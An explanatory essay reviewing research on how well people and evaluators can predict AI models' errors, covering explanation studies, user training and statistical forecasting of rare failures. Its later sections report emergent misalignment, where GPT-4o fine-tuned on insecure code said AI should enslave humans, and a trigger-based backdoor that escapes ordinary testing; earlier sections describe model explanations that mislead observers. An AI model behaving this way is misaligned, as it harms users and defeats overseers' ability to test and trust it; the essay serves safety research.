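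Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of their error than it did in smaller models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose as models got larger, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

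A model can become more consistent even as variance accounts for a larger share of its error. If its squared bias falls from 60 to 5 and its variance falls from 40 to 15, the share due to variance rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although total error falls from 100 to 20. However, a smaller share of the remaining error follows a pattern that users could learn.

Letting a model reason more overall slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for questions but often not for actions, because an agent usually can't undo sending an email or deleting a file.

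Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An overseer could not prepare for such accidents by working out the model's goal. But the researchers chose tasks on which they thought the training goals were sound, and they accept that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias (consistent error) could dominate as models improve.

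### Small changes in wording

Users often ask for the same thing in different words. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If an agent handles one request and fails on the other, the customer has no obvious reason to expect the failure.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests whether a model that follows one instruction also follows closely related ones. Its score, reliable@10, counts a success only if the model follows all ten instructions in a related set. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 scored 96 per cent by the ordinary measure and 88 per cent by reliable@10. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83.1 per cent and 40 per cent.

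These results also suggest that the failures clustered on certain instructions. If each version had failed independently, GPT-5 would have followed all ten only about 66 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-32B about 16 per cent, but both did better than that. A user might learn to recognise the instructions a model tends to fail on, but would have to try many variations to find them.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, minor changes to a question's wording often led both people and models into mistakes. Knowing that wording can mislead other people doesn't necessarily let someone tell which changes will mislead a model. Zhou and colleagues found that wording which worked well on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones, so testing a prompt on a hard task doesn't show that it is safe to use on easier ones.

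### Whether fewer errors are easier to foresee

Leading models now make far fewer mistakes than the models Zhou and colleagues first tested, so they are more reliable even if no one can predict the remaining mistakes. On the Korean exam questions, GPT-5.1 with its reasoning set to high scored 93.2 per cent (about 23 errors), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4 per cent (about 2 errors).

Someone who studied GPT-5.1's 23 errors might find a pattern in them, but Gemini 3 Pro's two errors are too few to show one. Users of Gemini 3 Pro therefore know less about where it fails, but they also have less to gain from knowing. If accepting a correct answer gains 1 point and accepting an error loses 9, avoiding every error would save 207 points with GPT-5.1 and only 18 with Gemini 3 Pro. But if people respond to the better model by giving it work in which an error loses 99 points, avoiding its two errors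 would save 198 points, almost as much as with GPT-5.1. Whether fewer errors solve the problem therefore depends partly on how much more people entrust to better models.

It is less clear whether the remaining errors are stranger. The best models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares models' wrong answers on its puzzles with people's. Statistical classifiers were worse at telling stronger models' errors from human ones, so the stronger models' mistakes were more like people's. This is some evidence that models are becoming easier to understand. But the comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model made at least one error, and it concerned which wrong answer they gave, whereas a user also needs to know which puzzles a model will get wrong.

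High scores on familiar tests also don't show that errors have become rare elsewhere. Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest models available when Zhang and colleagues found that it failed almost all of their visual tasks. A user who had seen only good results from it would have had no reason to expect those failures.

### Predicting success with statistics

A statistical tool may anticipate failures that people can't. One approach is to rate what each task demands, such as how much reasoning it takes, and to test how much of each demand a model can handle. The tool then compares a new task's demands with the model's abilities to estimate its chance of success. Morris and colleagues cite scales of cognitive difficulty that researchers proposed in 2025 for measuring abilities this way. The Korean exam results suggest that a single rating of how hard a task is for people would not be enough.

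Another approach uses the model's internal numbers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They then trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict from the numbers whether the answer would be right. Training the probe required many questions for which they already knew whether the model had succeeded.

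On problems from an American school mathematics competition, the probe predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, better than the problems' measured difficulty for students did. The correlation between difficulty for the model and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. The model still reasoned at greater length on problems that students find hard, including ones it solved reliably, so a user who took a long pause as a sign of likely failure would often be wrong.

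The probe became less accurate as the model improved. Lugoloobi and colleagues scored how well it ranked questions the model got right above those it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. On three sets of mathematics questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 92 per cent at the highest, while the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe scored 0.76 at the highest setting, which suggests that the information was still there but harder to extract. At the same setting, predictions from the words in the question scored 0.58, and predictions from its length scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

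Even imperfect predictions can be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to decide which of several models should answer each question. On one mathematics test, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 per cent lower cost. But they tested the method only on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of most commercial models don't have.

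## Whether explanations and training help people predict a model

Users who can't inspect a model's internal numbers can still ask it to explain an answer. A bank clerk who reads that a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's debts may expect it to reject other applicants with similar debts. The clerk could also take a short course on the model's known weaknesses before using it. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation offers information about process, and the course summarises past performance. Researchers have tested whether either helps people better predict what a model will do.

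### How to test an explanation

Simulatability is how well observers can predict a model's answer to a new input. To test whether explanations improve it, researchers show observers a question and the model's answer, then ask them to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The observers then read the model's explanation of its first answer and predict again. If their second predictions are more accurate, the explanations helped. Observers must predict the model's answer even when they think it will be wrong.

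Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed judging explanations by this kind of prediction in 2017. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested which explanations of AI systems helped people predict them. In 2024 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. They measured only how well observers predicted with an explanation. Later researchers also measured how well observers predicted without one, since observers may do well simply because the questions are easy.

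An explanation can pass this test without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. That may not matter to someone who only needs to predict the model, as long as the explanation keeps helping them predict its answers to new questions.

### What explanations did for people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers took 50 questions and changed each one in seven ways. Volunteers also rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

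Without explanations, volunteers predicted 61.4 per cent of the answers correctly. With explanations, they predicted 63.4 per cent correctly, but their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The results varied with the kind of change:

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
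| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

Each row covers 100 predictions, so explanations added about 15 correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a gain that small if volunteers changed about 60 or more of their predictions after reading the explanations. Their confidence rose much more, but some of that rise may come from considering the same question twice, since volunteers always saw the explanation second.

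When the researchers reversed an assumption, volunteers predicted GPT-4's responses less accurately than chance. They evidently had a consistent idea of how GPT-4 would respond, and it was usually wrong. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer corrected few of these mistakes.

The volunteers became more confident, much like the students who learned why an automated aid mistook shading for soldiers and then trusted it more, whether or not it deserved that trust.

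### When an explanation helps and when it misleads

The reasons volunteers wrote down suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the changed question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A volunteer concluded that few American students are guaranteed a lunch, and used this to predict the next answer.

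Explanations made little difference when the changed question was almost the same as the original. Volunteers already expected the model to give the same answer, and they were usually right.

Explanations also made little difference when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. For example, according to one explanation, something was possible "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed the conditions, and the volunteer could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

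Volunteers sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in an explanation. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. The comparison seemed relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer about police work.

These cases suggest that an explanation of one answer may not be enough to predict another, because it gives the reason that mattered in that case but not what could outweigh it. The clerk who reads that the model rejected one application because of the applicant's debts still doesn't know whether it will reject someone with the same debts and large savings.

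### Larger gains when models do the predicting

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits, but it used language models as the observers. The study tested explanations from 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Others were moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. The questions in each pair differed in only one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five models predicted the answers, first without the explanations and then with them.

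An observer who is already right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ is the accuracy with them. The result is the net share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove. It is 1 if they make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to about 82 per cent, a normalized gain of 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

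By the same formula, explanations reduced the human volunteers' errors by about 5 per cent (a normalized gain of 0.020/0.386), compared with about a third for other models predicting GPT-5.2.

These results are compatible because they come from different observers and different questions. A patient's record contains only a few details, so an explanation that names the important ones covers much of what can change. Questions about general knowledge can change in many more ways.

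The kind of observer also seems to matter. Hong and Roth also used models to predict answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may reflect the models making more predictions, since the researchers also tracked how often they made one. On the questions that volunteers answered, the predicting model agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Results from model observers are therefore weak evidence about people.

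### What the predicting models learned

All five predicting models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer, and some of the gain from explanations came from reducing this error. When the answer stayed the same, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35 per cent of the time without explanations and 18 per cent of the time with them. Simply predicting the same answer unless something important changed might have prevented some of these errors. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers already did something like this, so they had less to gain.

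The two predicting models that were most accurate to begin with also improved the least, by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have self-knowledge that is unavailable to outsiders by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For example, the gain for GPT-5 models was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other models.

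Most of the useful information was therefore not specific to the model. An explanation might remind the observer that a patient's age and type of chest pain matter in diagnosing heart disease. A cardiologist would already know this, and so might gain less from the explanation than a predicting model does.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a related problem with using models as observers. The models had to predict the decisions of programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They often seemed to sort the texts themselves instead of working out what the program would do. On several sets of texts, their predictions matched the program's decisions more than 70 per cent of the time before they had seen any of those decisions, and explanations then added little to their accuracy.

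Hiding the names of the categories makes this shortcut harder to use, but it creates another. Poché and colleagues wrote a sham explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which hidden category, and nothing about how the program worked. It scored higher than every real explanation based on concepts.

Mayne and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy that the observer reaches without an explanation, so the observer gets no credit for solving the task on its own. But the subtraction doesn't remove accuracy gained from what the explanation teaches the observer about the task, as the experiment with borrowed explanations shows.

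### Explanations that point the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they list, and in 15 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Someone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

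Overall, explanations helped least on these moral questions, with a normalized gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for questions about diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions about its moral choices substantially worse. An overseer who had found a model's medical explanations reliable would have had no reason to expect this.

When models estimated people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the changed detail was education or occupation. Changes in race, sex or age made no clear difference, so the results give little support to the idea that models mislead people mainly to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgments into words.

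No explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same questions many times and calculated that an observer who always predicted its most common answer would achieve a normalized gain of 78 per cent. The actual gain from explanations was 36 per cent. Random variation therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100 per cent, but most of it comes from what the explanations left out or got wrong.

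### Which kinds of explanation help

Explanations differ in form as well as accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds using three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, and the researchers counted how many more of its predictions matched exactly when it had an explanation:

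| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a model to read smoothly | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The researchers identified the influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. A single word gave the observer too little context. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose made it less useful than quoting the sentence in a plain template, so an explanation that reads well is not necessarily informative.

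Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but again much of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3, and an average of about 18 points when it predicted the other two models.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen 3 models. Short explanations written for users helped observers more than the models' reasoning did. The important points may have been harder to find in the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. The best form of explanation therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much the observer has to read.

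People may find a model's reasoning even harder to interpret. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. In each of 50 questions, participants tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers knew the answer because they had deleted each earlier sentence in turn and let the model continue. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

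This test is demanding because deleting a sentence may change only the order of the model's next steps, and a reader could miss that change while still following the arithmetic. But the result is evidence against a common practice, which is to find the step in these texts that seems decisive and assume the model depended on it.

Developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers. In one version, they added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The second model had to work out from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. Training the first model raised the second model's score by about 35 percentage points.

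Training improved predictions by only about 2 points on more general changes to the questions. The improvement on hints also didn't carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one. A model can apparently learn to report a kind of influence its trainers chose in advance, but this doesn't make its reasoning much more informative in general.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Often a user only needs to judge whether the answer on the screen is right, not predict what the model will answer next. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could do this. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

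The researchers measured resolution by how often a person gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

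In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words. The shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

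The wording about certainty was more useful. People gave lower probabilities when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so they looked only at the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and had better resolution. The researchers were reanalysing existing responses, and they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data, though they found the exact values made little difference.

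Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could sometimes tell that the model was likely to be wrong, but most knew too little about the subjects to give a better answer. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's had been right 39 per cent.

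### Teaching people where a model fails

An explanation comes with a particular answer, but people can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they use it, as operators did when they practised with faulty diagnostic aids. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, designed a way to produce such lessons automatically. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe it as a process with four stages:

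1. Researchers run the model on a set of questions and separate its correct answers from its errors.
2. A program looks for groups of similar questions on which the model often fails, and describes each group in words.
3. The researchers turn the descriptions into advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations, and teach it to users with practice questions.
4. They test whether the lessons worked.

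In Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, participants first tried an example with the AI system's help and learned whether they and the system had been right. They then read a description of the group the example belonged to, saw how well people and the system did on that group, and could browse other examples. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. These were the results:

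| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons but advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons improved accuracy on the photographs by about 5 percentage points but made no difference on the exam questions. Everyone who worked with the AI system, with or without lessons, received a card describing it and its average accuracy, so the comparison measures only what the lessons added beyond the card.

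The people in the last row saw advice during the task on whether to use the system for each case. The advice did not reliably help with the photographs. On the exam questions, people took about six seconds longer per question, and the advice seemed to make them less accurate, though the evidence for lower accuracy is weak.

One difference between the tasks is how well people did without help. On the photographs, they were about as accurate as the system, so someone who learned where it failed could rely on their own judgment there. On the exam questions, they were 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so distrusting it could lower their scores even where it was often wrong. For example, if GPT-3.5 got 40 per cent of a group of questions right and a person got 35 per cent, the person would do slightly worse by answering alone.

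### Measuring whether people anticipate errors

Stringham and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a person and a model working together is therefore the wrong measure of a lesson. They repeated the exam experiment with Mozannar and colleagues' questions and descriptions, but instead of answering the questions, participants said only whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain.

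The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. They judged 20 questions, took the lessons, then judged the same questions in a different order. Eighteen participants improved. If the lessons had no effect, the probability of an average change at least this large would be 0.0009. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.88, which researchers conventionally call large. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it improved by 11.

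This is better evidence that people can learn the advice than that they can predict the model. The researchers describe no comparison group that judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from practice. They also appear to have scored participants by whether they followed the advice, not by whether GPT-3.5 got each question right.

The scoring matters most for five questions that the researchers added because none of the lessons covered them. The correct response to these was apparently "uncertain", which participants never gave before the lessons and gave 63 per cent of the time afterwards. If these were five of the 20 questions, as seems likely from the numbers, that change alone raised the average score by about 16 points, which could be most or even all of the improvement. Recognising that a lesson doesn't apply is a useful skill, but people who had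 never seen the lessons could not have shown it.

Results varied by subject. Scores rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts and from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. Participants had correctly been told in one lesson that the model tended to do well on questions related to sociology, and they probably assumed that this included moral scenarios because the subjects seemed similar, much as people do when they generalize from a single answer.

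Volunteers with less support might do worse. The researchers first tried to recruit people online, but in two small pilots many gave careless answers or misunderstood the task. Even in the main study, some participants scored as low as 25 per cent after the lessons.

### Which failures are worth teaching

A lesson is useful only if the model's errors form groups that people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a group is worth teaching:

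coverage = errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions involve fractions, and it gets 20 of those wrong and 40 right. The fractions group has a coverage of 20 per cent (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong answers to 40 right). A group can have high coverage because its description is too broad. For example, "complex problem solving" might include most of a model's errors but also many correct answers.

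Under the reliance rule, users should avoid a group of questions when its error ratio is above 1/α, where α is, as before, the penalty for an accepted error. This assumes that they lose nothing by setting those questions aside. For example, using the model for the fractions questions gives a total of 40 − 20α, which is negative when α is more than 2. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which suits a task where an error does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the harm is nine times the good, the cut-off should be about 0.11.

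Finding the groups is difficult even when they exist. The researchers tested whether automatic methods could describe groups that were already known. A model then rated how well each description matched its group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. It described a group of abstract algebra questions as involving complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to most of mathematics. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common often worked better, with average ratings of up to 4.5. Vague descriptions may therefore be part of the reason the original lessons on exam questions failed.

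There may also be less to teach people about more capable models. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required. For GPT-3.5, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2 per cent, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. (These figures leave out one skill with an accuracy of zero, which would have been an obvious one to teach.) A cut-off below 0.5 would produce more lessons, but users would have more to remember and would reject more correct answers.

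## Whether evaluators can predict a frontier model's behaviour after release

Unlike ordinary users, evaluators can spend weeks on one model, run thousands of tests and sometimes inspect its internal numbers. But their predictions are harder to make, because they may need to know whether a model will do something disastrous once in a billion uses, whereas a user wants to know which answers are wrong. Developers' own researchers have the further difficulty of choosing what to train a model on before there is a finished model to test.

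### A result that specialists did not expect

In early 2025 a group of researchers including Jan Betley and Owain Evans asked AI safety researchers to say how surprising each result on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed results the group had already obtained with other plausible ones, and the respondents did not know which were real. According to Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, an early commentary on the work, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially a model's mention of Hitler and its hostility to humans.

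In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful behaviour that a model's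 developers did not intend.

Small changes to the training data made a large difference. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

The group found the effect by chance. Betley says in the commentary that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked one of these models whether it was aligned with human values, its self-rating was lower than they expected, so they investigated.

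The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. For GPT-4o, it fell to about 6 per cent on 48 further questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. A referee noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that it was around 3 per cent or less for the other models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also found a rate of 6 per cent in an open model trained on the insecure code, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. They reached 40 per cent by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice instead, but a model that goes from bad medical advice to bad marriage advice has generalized less than one that starts from code. The generalization from code to general malice is arguably weaker than the first headlines suggested.

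Betley and colleagues replied to the referees that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. This is right for the survey, since someone who expected no harmful answers was wrong whether the true rate was 6 or 20 per cent. The rate does affect how easily a test will find the problem, but even at 6 per cent, fifty answers would have a more than 95 per cent chance of including a harmful one. Evaluators who asked questions like those in the study would have noticed the problem quickly, but before this result they had little reason to ask them of a model trained to write code.

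After publication, many people said they could have predicted the result. One referee argued that it was unsurprising, because earlier research had found a single direction in models' internal numbers that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that complying with harmful requests is different from giving harmful answers to harmless ones, and that models trained only to stop refusing behaved differently in their tests. Another referee called the generalization "very surprising".

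The survey avoids the problem of hindsight because it came first, but it is limited evidence about specialists in general. Respondents rated how surprising the results were instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts. Researchers are also more likely to write papers about results that surprise people. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey". He also knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

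### Predicting what training data will do

People did better once they knew about the effect and only had to predict variations on it. An early commentator asked Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, which gave an 85 per cent chance of finding the same effect in a base model. (A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to be a helpful assistant.) Another commentator expected stronger models to show stronger effects. Betley and colleagues later reported evidence for both predictions, though they had to test the base model with questions set inside a programming task, which made harmful answers harder to distinguish from insecure code.

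Predicting how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment has proved more difficult. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers at OpenAI mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. Misalignment appeared when about 75 per cent of the examples were harmful for insecure code, but at 25 per cent for medical advice. A developer who assumed that the threshold for code also applied to medical advice would have greatly overestimated how much bad data was safe. Subtle errors also led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a person skimming the data for alarming examples could miss those with the largest effect.

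A more promising method uses the numbers a model computes internally. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared these numbers when a model's answers showed a trait, such as malice or flattery, and when they did not. The average difference is a direction that represents the trait. Before training the model on a dataset, the researchers measured how much further the dataset's answers lay along this direction than the model's own answers. The larger this gap, the more of the trait the model tended to show after training, so a developer can use the measure to flag data in advance. But the developer must first choose which traits to measure, and someone who did not expect training on code to produce malice would have had no reason to check coding data for it.

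Unexpected generalization has also happened in a developer's ordinary work. AI companies train some models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. In the podcast interview, Evans says that such models at Anthropic turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which Anthropic had not intended and did not know about while using the models internally.

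### What a clean set of tests can show

If specialists can't predict behaviour from training, they can still test the finished model. Suppose it fails in a share *p* of uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all go well is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result, evaluators usually set the chance of a clean result to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

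| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Three million failures is an upper bound, not an estimate. A model that passes 1,000 tests may never fail, but the tests alone can't rule out that many failures. By the same rule, an engineer who needs an error rate below one in 10,000 before giving an agent access to a database would need about 30,000 tests without an error.

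The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the model's future uses. Suppose that they leave out one kind of use, such as very long tasks with internet access, and that it makes up 1 per cent of what people do with the model. The model could fail every time it is used this way and still pass every test. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate across all uses is then about 1.3 per cent, or 13 million failures in a billion uses. A million clean tests would lower the bound only to just over 10 million, because the added tests would still leave out that kind of use.

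Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the user's message. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. An evaluator who did not know the trigger could run many ordinary tests without finding anything wrong.

Evaluators partly compensate by choosing situations that are more likely than ordinary use to provoke bad behaviour. If a model never misbehaves in these tests, that is stronger evidence than the formula suggests, provided the situations really are more likely to provoke the behaviour in question. But when a model does misbehave, the failure rate doesn't show how often it will do so in ordinary use.

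### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Evaluators can also learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Since a model's answers vary, a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test might get a dangerous one once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt gets a dangerous answer, which they call the elicitation probability. For a particular harmful text, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of the text, even if the model never produces that text in testing.

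They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts. These invented figures show the kind of pattern they use:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros. An evaluator who had tested only 1,000 prompts, and had probably never seen the behaviour, could extend the pattern and expect the behaviour to appear soon after release. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They extend this line to larger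 numbers of prompts.

The researchers tested this on behaviours such as seeking power and giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to fit the line. For misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That accuracy is useful when the forecast is far from the limit an evaluator would accept. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 uses, a forecast of one in ten million is reassuring even if it is ten times too low, but with a forecast of one in 20,000, the true risk could be above the limit.

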